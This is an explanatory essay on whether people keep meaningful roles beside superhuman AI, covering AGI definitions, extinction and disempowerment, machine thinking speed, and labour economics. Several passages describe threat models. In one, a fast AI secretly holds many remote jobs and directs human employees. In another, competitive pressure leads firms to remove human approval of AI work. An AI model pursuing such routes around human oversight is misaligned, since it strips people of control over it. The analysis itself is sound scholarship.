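# Whether People Can Keep Meaningful Roles Alongside Superhuman AI, and Whether a Risk of Extinction Is Acceptable

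## What would it mean for people to keep a meaningful role?

Researchers, philosophers and novelists have long asked what would become of people if machines surpassed them at almost every kind of thinking. The debate centers on what people would be for in a world run largely by better minds, and how large a risk of human extinction anyone may take to reach that world. The answers depend on each other, because someone who thinks people would flourish beside such machines has more reason to accept some danger on the way than someone who expects a comfortable but pointless existence.

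People worried about this before computers existed. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (2018), a survey of 150 years of writing about evolving machines, collects several guesses at how people would spend their time once machines met all their needs. E. M. Forster's characters trade ideas and study the history of the world before the Machine. The scientist J. D. Bernal expected people to turn to science, art and religion. In a story by John W. Campbell, they play games, fall in love and begin to worship the Machine, which leaves the planet so that they can learn to live without it. Some recent writers compare the people of such a future to garden plants, slow-growing and dependent on a gardener. In *The human biological advantage over AI*, Stewart (2024) asks whether people would still have a valued role once AI exceeded them in almost every respect, or whether they were only a stage on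 the way to AI.

### AGI, superintelligence and where AI stands

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as a skilled person. Definitions differ over who that person is and what counts as work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) compares machines with a well-educated adult, using the kinds of test that psychologists give people, and a score of 100% means AGI. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, compares machines with human experts instead, but only on intellectual tasks that a person can do at a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he points out that this leaves out physical work, dealing with other people, and most actual jobs, in which computer work is one task among many. A machine could therefore pass his test and still leave people plenty to do. According to *Definitional alignment before capability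 alignment* (2026), the 2025 definition leaves open whether good performance on request is enough. This matters for human roles because a system that works only on request still needs somebody to make the request.

Superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field. People often conflate it with artificial general intelligence (AGI) in public debate, but Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes how broad a system's abilities are from how strong they are. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Superintelligence requires both breadth and superhuman ability. Ben Goertzel, one of the early researchers to adopt the term AGI, told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point", so he sees no reason for machines to stop there. The philosopher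 Shannon Vallor (2024), in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, objects to the word "superhuman" and warns that describing AI this way implicitly erases what is most important about being human. Her warning applies to the definition above, which is based on intellectual performance and doesn't address how much of a person's worth depends on it.

In December 2026 the best AI systems are close to AGI by some definitions and short of it by others. In September, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally AGI had arrived. The AGI Society replied in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that he had named no definition or test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Within days of his remarks, OpenAI announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations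 of fluid flow, and that Astra had formalized and verified the proof. AI has had more trouble with ordinary office work. On October 26, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models scored 65% on average on jobs that staff at their research group, Epoch AI, do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. In November, Hong tried six models, including the two strongest, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick called one of those two, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, "almost" AGI.

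### Extinction and disempowerment

Extinction risk is the probability that a given cause, here advanced AI, kills every human being. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that a catastrophe that killed billions would not be extinction if anyone survived. Anyone who predicts extinction therefore has to explain more than how AI could wreck the world economy, because people live across the globe, some depend on modern infrastructure far less than others, and survivors can adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki also note that some analysts consider a civilization to be a continuation of ours if human descendants or other successors carry it on. On that view, the end of the species and the end of humanity's future are separate events.

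Disempowerment means that people survive but lose real influence over the course of civilization, perhaps permanently. It can coexist with good health and material prosperity. Delegating decisions is not in itself disempowerment, because people do it all the time and keep the ability to take those decisions back. Sienicki and Sienicki consider disempowerment permanent only if people lose both their influence and every realistic means of restoring it, though laws and titles may remain.

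Disempowerment can also arrive without any disaster, which affects how one adds up the danger. Let *C* stand for a civilization-scale catastrophe in which AI plays a part. Let *E* stand for any of three permanent outcomes: extinction, a collapse from which civilization cannot recover, or disempowerment. Then

P(*E*) = P(*E* and *C*) + P(*E* and not *C*).

The last term covers the slow route, in which institutions pass one decision after another to machines and nobody can later reverse the process. An estimate based only on catastrophes implicitly sets this term to zero.

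"Loss of control" is a narrower term than "disempowerment". The 2026 AI Safety Report, which *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) quotes, uses it for situations in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Disempowerment concerns people's influence, which they could lose even to AI systems that never disobeyed an instruction.

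### Four things that "role" can mean

When people ask whether humanity will keep a role, they may have any of four things in mind.

A meaningful role could mean **being useful to others**, so that they gain from what a person does and would miss it if it stopped. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence would gain almost nothing by including people in its projects. Its example is chess, where a human working with a machine plays better than a human alone but worse than the machine alone.

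**Holding power.** *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. A person whose wishes all come true is therefore not in control if someone else planted those wishes. Control also depends on which person or group is considered, and at what level. For example, a citizen may run a household but have no say in a war. On this definition, people can hold power without commanding every machine, provided they can still set and reach the goals they care about. They can also lose control through disruption alone, without any AI gaining it.

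**Living a life one finds meaningful.** Each person judges this for themselves. Many people want to make a difference, and *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) warns that full automation of human work would prevent this. Others find meaning in things that make little difference to the world, such as friendship, worship or gardening.

**Being well off.** This covers health, safety, comfort and enough resources to do as one likes.

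In ordinary life, it is already possible to have some of the four without the others. A worker in a dull, badly paid job is useful but may have little else. A constitutional monarch lives in comfort and signs the laws, but the elected government decides what is in them. A retired person on a small pension may have empty days and no one who depends on them, but still has a share of power through the vote. A child in a poor but happy home does no work that anyone needs and decides almost nothing, but may find every day absorbing. A pet cat gets food, warmth and veterinary care even if it ignores everyone in the household.

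| Case | Useful to others | Holds power | Finds life meaningful | Well off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker in a dull, badly paid job | Yes | Little | No | No |
| Constitutional monarch | For ceremonies | Mostly in name | Perhaps | Yes |
| Retired voter, poor and bored | No | A share | No | No |
| Child in a poor, happy home | No | No | Yes | No |
| Aloof pet | No | No | Hard to say | Yes |

The entries would differ for other workers or pensioners. The table shows only that no column guarantees another, so a promise that AI will make everyone rich addresses only one of the four columns.

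In practice, people's usefulness and their power affect each other. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario that begins in 2030, when robots join the workforce as legal persons. They overtake people in almost all remaining work and become the main producers and consumers. Only a tiny fraction of people still matter to the economy, as owners of robots. The robots then outnumber human voters, and people have little political power even as a bloc. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast, and it requires giving robots the vote, which legislatures could refuse to do. Still, it is a reason not to assume that people could give up their usefulness and keep their power without effort.

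Stewart defends the second column on moral grounds. He argues that people should go on leading however capable AI becomes, because only beings with a biological nervous system can feel pain and love and so understand how their actions affect others. His argument depends heavily on the premise that no one can build or simulate such a system, which he mostly asserts rather than proves. Even a sound argument that people deserve to lead would not ensure that they do, since many monarchs lost power despite elaborate arguments for their right to rule.

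### The decorative role

The monarch and the pet illustrate the outcome that many writers on superintelligence now describe. In a decorative role, AI keeps people and perhaps cherishes them, but nothing important depends on what they do or decide. They are comfortable but neither useful nor powerful, and they may or may not find their lives meaningful. A simple test for such a role is whether different choices by people would have changed the course of civilization or their own safety and supplies. People in a decorative role could still matter enormously to each other, as a father does to his daughter, but they could not change the arrangement under which they live.

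The retired person and the child both fall outside the definition. A pensioner with a vote helps choose the government that pays the pension. A child has no such power yet but will gain it with age, and good parents prepare for that, whereas a pet will never gain it. This is the distinction Sienicki and Sienicki draw between having little influence now and having no way of ever gaining it.

In a 1987 interview, Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, imagined a time when "we will be to robots what dogs are to humans" and added that he was rooting for the machines. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon* interprets the remark as a picture of companionship and mutual love. The comparison also implies dependence, since a dog's owner decides how well it lives.

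*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes this future more fully. It predicts that people will survive with a high quality of life on a tiny share of the available resources, while AIs hold the rest. It argues that being useless to AIs would protect people. Factory-farmed animals suffer because farmers extract something valuable from them, whereas a mature superintelligence would have no use for people and so no motive to treat them badly for gain. Keeping them well would also take very little of its resources. The argument assumes that AIs care about humanity at least slightly, much as people would want to save an existing civilization of intelligent octopuses if doing so were safe and took few resources. A commenter replied that this balance is fragile, because people would die out if the AIs cared a little less, and people's preferences would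 carry some weight if the AIs cared a little more.

The decorative role is one of several kinds of disempowerment. Chin and colleagues summarize three kinds distinguished by the philosopher Adam Bales: domination, in which AI systems actively exercise power over people; incapacitation, in which they undermine people's ability to get desirable things; and disenfranchisement, in which they play the key part in determining humanity's future. People in a decorative role are disenfranchised, though they can still live comfortably and need not be taking orders from anyone. The loss may extend beyond politics and the economy to culture. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes a culture made largely by machines, which people passively consume and no longer help create.

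### Two views of what is at stake

Whether such a future would justify a risk of extinction depends partly on whose lives count. On the person-affecting view, a choice is good or bad because of its effects on people who exist now or will exist regardless of the choice. On the impersonal view, the total good in the world matters, including the good in lives that would exist only because of the choice.

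The person-affecting and impersonal views can disagree sharply, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that launching superintelligence (putting it into wide use) today has a 10% chance of killing everyone and a 90% chance of giving everyone now alive a much longer and healthier life. Waiting a century would cut the risk to 1%, but nearly everyone now alive would die of old age first. The person-affecting view may well favor launching today, since people now alive could gain decades or more of life, and it gives no weight to people whose birth depends on the decision. The impersonal view also counts those people, so if a surviving humanity would have a trillion descendants, the extra nine percentage points of risk would mean 90 billion fewer lives on average, more than ten times the number of people now living. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper on the timing of superintelligence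 considers the choice mainly from the standpoint of people alive today.

The two views also judge the decorative role differently. For a person of seventy with a failing heart, centuries of comfortable irrelevance could be an enormous gain. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* considers humanity's whole future, which might otherwise extend to about four billion reachable galaxies, and counts the same outcome as the loss of nearly all of it. On that scale even a delay of a thousand years would matter little, and the remaining reason to hurry is mostly the health and longer lives of people alive now.

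## How much faster could machines think, and would that make people irrelevant?

The comparison of people with garden plants began as an argument about speed in James Lovelock's 2019 book *Novacene*. Lovelock, the British scientist behind the Gaia hypothesis (the idea that living things and their surroundings together keep the Earth habitable), expected AI systems to design and build a new form of electronic life. He called these beings cyborgs, meaning self-sufficient organisms made of engineered materials.

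In a passage reprinted in Peter Fisk's *James Lovelock at 100* (2019), Lovelock writes that cyborgs could in theory think a million times faster than people. In practice he expects them to be about 10,000 times faster, the same gap he puts between people and plants, so a cyborg would see a person much as we see a growing garden.

In a *Science Focus* interview, James Lovelock linked the figure to the brain's wiring, saying that signals travel about 10,000 times more slowly along neurons than along copper wire. Textbook values make the gap much wider. The fastest human nerve fibers carry signals at around 100 meters per second and a copper cable at around 200 million, a ratio of two million, which is closer to his theoretical figure than to his practical one. The comparison with plants is harder to check because plants have no nervous system and nobody agrees on what their speed of thought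 would be. Lovelock also makes some arithmetic errors. He writes that a flight to Australia, which takes about a day, would feel to a cyborg like 3,000 years. At 10,000 times human speed it would feel like 27 years, and 3,000 years would require a ratio of about a million.

Lovelock did not find the prospect grim. In an essay adapted from the book, Nautilus' *Gaia Will Soon Belong to the Cyborgs* (2020), he suggests that cyborg scientists may exhibit live humans, much as Londoners go to Kew Gardens to look at the plants. He told the journalist Powell, in *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future*, that people would not bore the cyborgs any more than trees bore a family visiting an arboretum. Both comparisons give people a decorative but fairly pleasant role. He was also optimistic because he thought electronic life would need living things to keep the planet cool.

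He sometimes compared people to dogs instead, as Claude Shannon had done in 1987. TechRadar's quotation of Shannon combines his answers to two different questions. In the original interview (Liversidge, 1987, *Profile of Claude Shannon*), Shannon says he is "rooting for machines" when asked whether strong chess computers depress him. He mentions dogs later, when asked about making friends with a robot, and his reason is that microchips keep getting smaller and faster. The comparison to dogs is gentler than the one to plants, because dogs live at the same pace as their owners, who can call them, play with them and read their moods. Dogs differ from us in ability, whereas Lovelock's plants differ from us above all in speed.

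### Ten million to one

Andrew Critch, a researcher on AI risk, drew a much darker conclusion from a larger number. He wrote in 2022 that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than human brain cells. One reader worked out where the figure probably came from. A chip that runs at 1 gigahertz goes through a billion cycles a second, a neuron can fire perhaps 100 times a second, and

1,000,000,000 ÷ 100 = 10,000,000.

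Critch asked people to imagine AI systems all over the world making decisions at that speed for a year, which would give the machines 10 million years of experience. Meanwhile, people would stand around like plants or rocks, which a machine could take apart for fuel. He illustrated this with a slow-motion video, filmed as a train came to a stop, in which the people barely move. He had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of whom also saw the video. He reported that all of them seemed more thoughtful afterwards, and that those who saw the video spent considerably longer coming up with their own ideas of what could go wrong. Critch judged the reactions himself, and the trial tested whether the comparison persuades people, not whether it is accurate. Another reader calculated from the camera's frame rate that the video slows life down only about 26 times. People already look almost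 motionless at that ratio, so the video cannot convey what a ratio of 10 million would be like.

Critch later estimated that within the coming decade machines could think between 100 and 1,000,000 times as fast as people, and he considered the lower figure almost certain and the upper one conceivable. The top of his range is 10,000 times the bottom, the same factor that Lovelock puts between people and plants. Converting these ratios into subjective time, meaning how long a period would seem to a mind that thought without a break, shows how much difference the choice of ratio makes.

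| Speed ratio | One second would seem like | One day would seem like |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Under 2 minutes | Over 3 months |
| 10,000 | Nearly 3 hours | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 12 days | 2,700 years |
| 10,000,000 | Nearly 4 months | 27,000 years |

For a machine that thinks 100 times faster than a person, a conversation with one would be like getting a letter every few hours. If it thought 10 million times faster, the gap between one word and the next would be like months.

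### A fast chip is not a fast thinker

A speed ratio is how many times faster one mind does the same mental work than another. Dividing a chip's clock rate by a neuron's firing rate does not measure that. Chips passed 1 gigahertz in 2000, so by that calculation computers had Critch's 10-million-to-one advantage for about two decades before any could hold a decent conversation. According to *The Man-Machines*, a chapter of a biography of Shannon, he proposed in 1984 that by 2001 researchers might have a program that proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. By 2001 chips were fast enough by Critch's measure, but nobody knew how to write the program.

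The clock-rate comparison goes wrong because a brain gets its results from an enormous number of slow parts that all work at once. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, according to Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. Suppose each synapse performs one simple operation 100 times a second. The whole brain then performs

10¹⁴ × 100 = 10¹⁶ operations per second.

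A 1-gigahertz processor that performs one operation per cycle completes 10⁹ operations per second, so it would need 10⁷ seconds, or nearly four months, to do one second of the brain's work. By this measure the machine is 10 million times slower than the brain, even though the calculation uses the same two rates that earlier made it 10 million times faster. Real AI chips avoid this problem by performing huge numbers of operations at once, as brains do, and a well-designed program may not need to imitate every synapse. The true ratio therefore depends on the clock speed, the number of operations performed at once, and how closely the program has to imitate the brain.

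The firing rate is just as hard to define. Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, put the average for a neuron in the mammalian cortex at a few spikes per second, but they also mention optic nerve fibers that signal an event to within a thousandth of a second. A gigahertz is hundreds of millions of times the first rate and one million times a rate of 1,000 per second.

A more careful version of the argument allows for engineers being much worse than evolution at making parts work together. If chips are 10 million times faster than neurons and engineers are 100,000 times worse at this, their machines would still think 100 times faster than people. The 100,000 is a guess, but the argument makes a 100-fold speedup much easier to believe than a 10-million-fold one. One of Critch's critics, who pointed out that modern hardware struggles to identify objects in video at 60 frames a second,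 still thought 100-fold quite plausible.

### How fast today's models are

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words and average roughly three-quarters of a word in English. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at up to 69 tokens per second. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 54 in the company's tests. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives 78 for the leading model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company. Some models are built for speed. One of them, Mercury 2, ranked first of 87 models at 1,075 tokens per second in MEO Advisors' *Median output throughput (tokens/s)* from June 2026.

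Zheng and Meister take 120 words per minute as the speed of an advanced typist and 160 as a comfortable pace for a spoken presentation. Their figures for human reading convert to roughly 340 to 540 words per minute.

| | Words per minute | Multiple of human speech |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced typist | 120 | 0.75 |
| Spoken presentation | 160 | 1 |
| Reader | 340–540 | 2–3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,400 | 15 |
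| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3,100 | 19 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,500 | 22 |
| Mercury 2 | 48,000 | 300 |

For three of the four models, the speed gap with human speech is therefore still smaller than the gap between the video Critch showed and ordinary life. The models' speed also depends partly on price and design. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a fast mode for Claude Opus 5 that runs about two and a half times as fast as the standard 53 tokens per second. Most of the chip's speed advantage goes into computing each token. A 1-gigahertz chip goes through more than 18 million cycles in the time GPT-6 Astra takes to produce one token.

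Writing speed can overstate or understate how much faster a model works than a person. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, so their answers arrive more slowly than the table suggests. For this reason, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* also ranks models by the time they take per task. The quickest in November 2026 was GPT-6 Luna on its low setting, at 0.6 minutes, while Claude Fable 5.2 led on intelligence. Writing speed can also understate the difference, because people spend most of their working time on things other than typing. Suppose an analyst needs a 40-hour week to research and write a report, and a model needs 20 minutes, including all its reasoning. The model is then 120 times faster, even though it writes only 20 times faster than the analyst types. This comparison assumes that the two reports are equally good, which isn't yet true for a lot of office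 work.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also offer a way to measure people and machines on one scale. They count bits, where one bit is the information needed to settle a yes-or-no question. In the game Twenty Questions, a skilled guesser can single out one thing from about a million possibilities, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The other player had a few seconds to choose that thing, so the choice took place at 10 bits per second or less. An advanced typist comes out about the same:

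2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second.

Each character counts for only about one bit because English is so predictable. To test whether finger speed limits the rate, Zheng and Meister looked at tasks that separate taking information in from acting on it. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at nearly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorized a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. The senses gather something like a billion bits per second, but almost none of that affects what the person does.

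On this scale GPT-6 Astra writes at about 200 bits per second, some 20 times the human figure, and Mercury 2 at about 4,000.

*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the human figure of 10 bits per second counts only what changes the outcome of the task. Pressing a different key counts, but pressing the same key harder, or blinking, does not. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) notes that the figure is also contested. A study of 17 languages put speech at 39 bits per second, and Zheng and Meister include that result in their own table. Using 39 instead of 10 reduces GPT-6 Astra's lead over a human speaker to about five to one. With either figure, human thought runs at tens of bits per second and the leading models at hundreds.

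Zheng and Meister find that a single neuron in the cortex transmits about 10 bits per second, about the same rate as a whole person. They call this a paradox and do not claim to have explained it, so for now the speed of neurons is a poor guide to how fast people think.

Some people hope to close the gap with machines by speeding up humans. Elon Musk has said that his brain-implant company, Neuralink, exists to give people a high-bandwidth link to AI, because fingers are too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, so a telephone would work as well. Their prediction may be too confident. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* points out that the existing estimates all come from people using an ordinary body and a fixed interface, so they do not directly measure what a brain could do through a different one. Even a tenfold improvement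 would leave people slower than GPT-6 Astra.

### One fast mind or many copies

People think about one thing at a time. At a party they can follow only one conversation out of dozens, and even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A company that owns an AI model can run thousands of copies of it at once, which is a separate advantage from speed.

A thousand copies of an AI, each working at human speed, can check a thousand contracts in the time a lawyer takes to check one. But they cannot finish a long proof a thousand times sooner if every step depends on the one before. A single AI running a thousand times faster could do both.

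When the work involves people, copies help more than speed does. One reader of Critch's argument imagined an AI that phones thousands of people at once, gives each its full attention, and hangs up on anyone it fails to persuade. Each call lasts as long as the person needs, so a faster mind gains little within the call except time to prepare its answers. A copy running at human speed would find the pace of the conversation normal. The comparison of people to plants therefore applies only if each AI mind thinks much faster than a person. A huge population of AIs running at human speed could take over most of the world's work without seeing anybody as slow.

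### From slowness to irrelevance

The argument from speed to irrelevance runs as follows:

1. Machines will think much faster than people.
2. To a much faster mind, people will look inert.
3. Minds disregard things that look inert.
4. So machines will disregard people.

Today's models already meet the first premise if "much faster" means 15 or 20 times. At 10,000 times it is speculation.

There is some evidence that a creature's speed affects whether people see it as having a mind. *Timescale Halo* describes earlier experiments in which people credited dogs and cats, which move at about our speed, with more mental abilities than turtles or hummingbirds. In the paper's new studies, which covered only human beings, participants rated people who moved at a normal speed more favorably than those who moved slowly or quickly. The hummingbird result complicates the argument, since hummingbirds get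 less credit for being too fast. People seem to favor their own pace, so machines with a similar bias might well underrate us, and we might underrate them for the same reason.

But a bias at first sight is easy to correct. Botanists speed up film of plants to watch them climb and turn toward the light, and a machine could do the same with film of people. It could also read what they write, where a sentence looks the same whether it took a second or a minute to compose. And a machine wouldn't have to sit through the wait. Lovelock's bored passenger on the flight to Australia could switch itself off until landing, and a language model does no computing between one message and the next, however slow the reply.

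The weakest step in Critch's argument is the one from looking inert to being disregarded. People disregard plants mostly because plants seem unable to feel, want or say anything. Slowness has little to do with it. Houseflies react faster than we do, and most people swat them without a thought. Zheng and Meister analyzed recordings of a tethered fly's steering and got a rate of only 0.62 bits per second, so a creature can react quickly even though its behavior carries little information. They also cite a paralyzed patient whose brain implant turns imagined handwriting into text at about 1.5 bits per second, a small fraction of the typist's speed. Nobody thinks the patient matters less because of that. Critch supports his case by saying that civilization shows little regard for plants, wildlife or insects, but deer and wasps are not slow. If humans neglect them too, something other than slowness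 must explain it, such as how little power they have over us.

Lovelock and Critch agree that people will be like plants to the machines, but Lovelock expects botanical gardens and Critch expects biofuel. They disagree about what goals the machines will have, which the comparison to plants doesn't settle.

Faster machines could still harm people without disregarding them. Zheng and Meister predict that once the last human driver retires, engineers will rebuild the roads for machines that think at kilobits per second, and people will have to stay off them as snails should stay off the highway. A driver who runs over a snail usually has no opinion about snails. The snail is hit because it cannot react in time on a road that was not designed for it. This version of the argument requires only the first premise and a world rebuilt to suit the machines.

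### What fast minds would have to wait for

A machine that thinks 10,000 times faster than a person does not act 10,000 times faster. Lovelock accepted this, and wrote that his cyborgs would move no faster than we do. In the debate over Critch's argument, one critic worked through the case of a military drone. Kinetic energy is

*E* = ½*mv*²,

so a drone that flies 100 times faster needs 10,000 times the energy. It also has to receive that energy in a hundredth of the time, which means a million times the power. No existing drone could survive that, and an AI that took one over would have to fly it at its normal speed.

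Energy also limits how fast a machine could think. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A machine that needed the same energy per thought would use 2 kilowatts at 100 times human speed, about as much as an electric kettle, and 200 kilowatts at 10,000 times. At 10 million times, a single mind would use 200 megawatts, the output of a small power station, and would have to get rid of all that heat. These figures would be lower or higher depending on how efficient the chips were. Distance is a firmer limit. Light takes about 0.07 seconds to travel halfway around the Earth, so a mind 10 million times faster than ours would seem to wait more than two weeks for a reply from the other side of the world.

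Faster thinking would not make an experiment run faster, either. A six-month drug trial would last 5,000 subjective years for a mind 10,000 times faster than a person. The mind could use the wait to plan, and would probably learn more from each result and need fewer trials, but patients would not recover or relapse any sooner. To illustrate a ratio of 100, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has described an ordinary person in England who lives from 1520 to 2020 but experiences only five years. For that person, railways, the telegraph and the telephone all arrive within months of each other. The comparison holds only if everything in the machines' world speeds up, including their factories and laboratories. If only their thinking speeds up, much less will change in five years.

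Some activities, such as writing software, trading shares, breaking into computers and playing computer games, have almost no physical part. Zheng and Meister note that tournament organizers let programs play the strategy game StarCraft against people only at a rate of action that people can sustain. An AI can also get people to do physical work for it. One participant in the debate suggested that a fast AI might hold a thousand remote jobs at once, use the wages to set up companies, and send an employee wherever somebody has to be present. That plan still depends on people, who move at human speed and might notice something odd.

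People's slowness is also a reason to do without them. Another participant argued that AI systems that can bypass people, and people who hand more decisions to AI, will outcompete those that don't. He compared the situation to a war or a business rivalry in which one side can act on only four days a year. A speed ratio of about 100 is equivalent to that, and few advantages would make up for it.

### An hour of approval

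This incentive could be very strong. Suppose a process takes ten hours, including one hour for a person to review and approve the work. Machines then do the other nine hours of work 1,000 times faster, in 32 seconds. The whole process now takes one hour and 32 seconds, which is about ten times faster than before, and the review accounts for 99% of that time. If the owners automate the review at the same speed, the process takes 36 seconds, which is about 100 times faster again.

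In general, let *h* be the share of the original time that the person took, and *s* the speed of the machines relative to people. As a fraction of the original, the new time is

*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*.

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. However large *s* becomes, the time can never fall below *h*, so with one hour of approval in ten, even infinitely fast machines make the process only ten times as fast. Removing the person as well speeds it up by a further factor of

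*hs* + (1 − *h*).

That factor grows almost in proportion to the speed of the machines.

| Speed of machines | Time with human approval | Share taken by approval | Time without it | Gain from removing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 h 54 min | 53% | 1 h | 1.9 times |
| 100 times | 1 h 5 min | 92% | 6 min | 11 times |
| 1,000 times | 1 h 32 s | 99% | 36 s | 101 times |
| 10,000 times | 1 h 3 s | 99.9% | 3.6 s | 1,001 times |

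Because slow people hold back fast machines, owners are under pressure to remove the people. With machines ten times as fast, an owner who drops human approval saves 54 minutes and may not think that worth the risk. With machines 1,000 times as fast, the saving is only a few minutes larger, but a competitor who drops approval can finish a hundred rounds of work while the owner waits for one signature. At that speed, even an excellent and well-liked approver would account for 99% of the delay, so the pressure to remove people would exist even if the machines didn't look down on anybody.

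There are ways to keep a person involved that slow the work less. Hiring more approvers lets more cases through at once, though each still takes an hour. Checking a random sample is faster. If a person approves one case in every hundred and the rest go ahead without approval, the average case takes about 68 seconds, over 500 times faster than the original ten hours. That keeps about half of the possible gain in speed, but 99 mistakes in every hundred would get past the reviewer. A law requiring every firm to keep its approver would remove the advantage of dropping one, much as tournament organizers' rules do in StarCraft. Critch has called for internationally enforced speed limits on AI, which would do the same on a much larger scale. The faster machines got, the more firms and governments would gain by ignoring such a limit.

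The pressure to remove human approval also depends on how much of the work is physical. If the ten-hour process came at the end of a six-month drug trial, removing the hour of approval would save about 0.02% of the total time, and a sensible company would keep the safety check. In computer security, an attack can be over within minutes, so a defender who had to wait an hour for permission to respond might be too late to stop it.

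## Would anyone still need human work?

A company that stops waiting for a slow person's approval might still hire that person for other work. Economists expect this because of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo worked out in 1817 to explain trade between countries. A producer has a comparative advantage in making something if it gives up less of other things to make it than other producers would. Noahpinion's *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, by the economics writer Noah Smith, uses the textbook example of a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary. He employs the secretary anyway, because an hour he spends typing is an hour he can't spend on deals.

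The same reasoning applies if the better producer is a machine. Suppose an hour of computing yields either 1,000 units of research or 100 units of care for the sick, while an hour of human work yields 1 unit of either.

| | Research per hour | Care per hour | Research lost per unit of care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| A person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine is better than people at both care and research, but each unit of care it provides takes the place of ten units of research, compared with one for a person. If its owner moves one hour of computing from care to research, the world loses 100 units of care and gains 1,000 of research. A hundred people can provide the missing care in an hour. They could have produced only 100 units of research in that time, so the owner could give them 500 of the extra units in return and both sides would be better off. People therefore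 have something to trade even with a far better producer, unless it is better at everything in exactly the same proportion.

Comparative advantage assures people of some work, but not of a wage they can live on. If an hour of computing costs $2 and provides 100 units of care, nobody will pay more than 2 cents an hour to a person who provides one unit in that time. If other uses of computing become so valuable that its price rises to $2,000 an hour, the most that person could earn rises to $20 an hour. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a post on LessWrong, points out that comparative advantage doesn't determine the number of jobs either. Whether a wage is enough depends on the price of what people need, and two cents an hour might be plenty if machines made food and housing almost free.

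Smith expects computing to stay expensive. He argues that more computing makes society richer, and a richer society finds more valuable things to do with it. Recent prices give some support for this view. In June 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel noted that renting an H100, an AI chip several years old, cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had since come out.

### Growth after AGI

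In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo asks what happens if computing becomes abundant anyway. He assumes that a finite amount of computing can do any kind of work, including physical work and therapy, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as hospitality, crafts and perhaps academic economics, can stay the same size without slowing growth.

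In the model, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work. If only people did one of the bottleneck tasks, their limited number would hold back the whole economy while computing power accumulated elsewhere, and eventually it would be worth using some of that power on the task. This is consistent with Ricardo's argument that people should specialize in something, because they could go on doing the task alongside the machines or keep some supplementary work to themselves.

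When all work is bottleneck work, total output becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the supply of computing, *H* is the computing it would take to replace all human workers, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing. Workers earn exactly what it would cost to replace them, so the ceiling in the care example becomes the wage. For supplementary work that people keep to themselves, the wage is lower still. So many people are available to do it that owners would rather spend their computing on something else.

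Labor's share of income, meaning the part that goes to people for working and not to owners of machines, land and companies, is then

*H*/(*Q* + *H*),

which falls toward zero as *Q* grows. Restrepo's numbers suggest how far off that is. He puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second and the world's computers, using an estimate from 2023, at 10²¹. Even with the lower figure for the brain, eight billion people are equivalent to 80,000 times as much computing as that. It would take about 16 doublings for the machines to catch up and labor's share to fall to half. At 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which he cites as a possible long-run limit, labor's share would be practically nothing. Other models agree on the direction. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, review the field and find that fully automating production raises growth and lowers labor's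 share under a wide range of assumptions.

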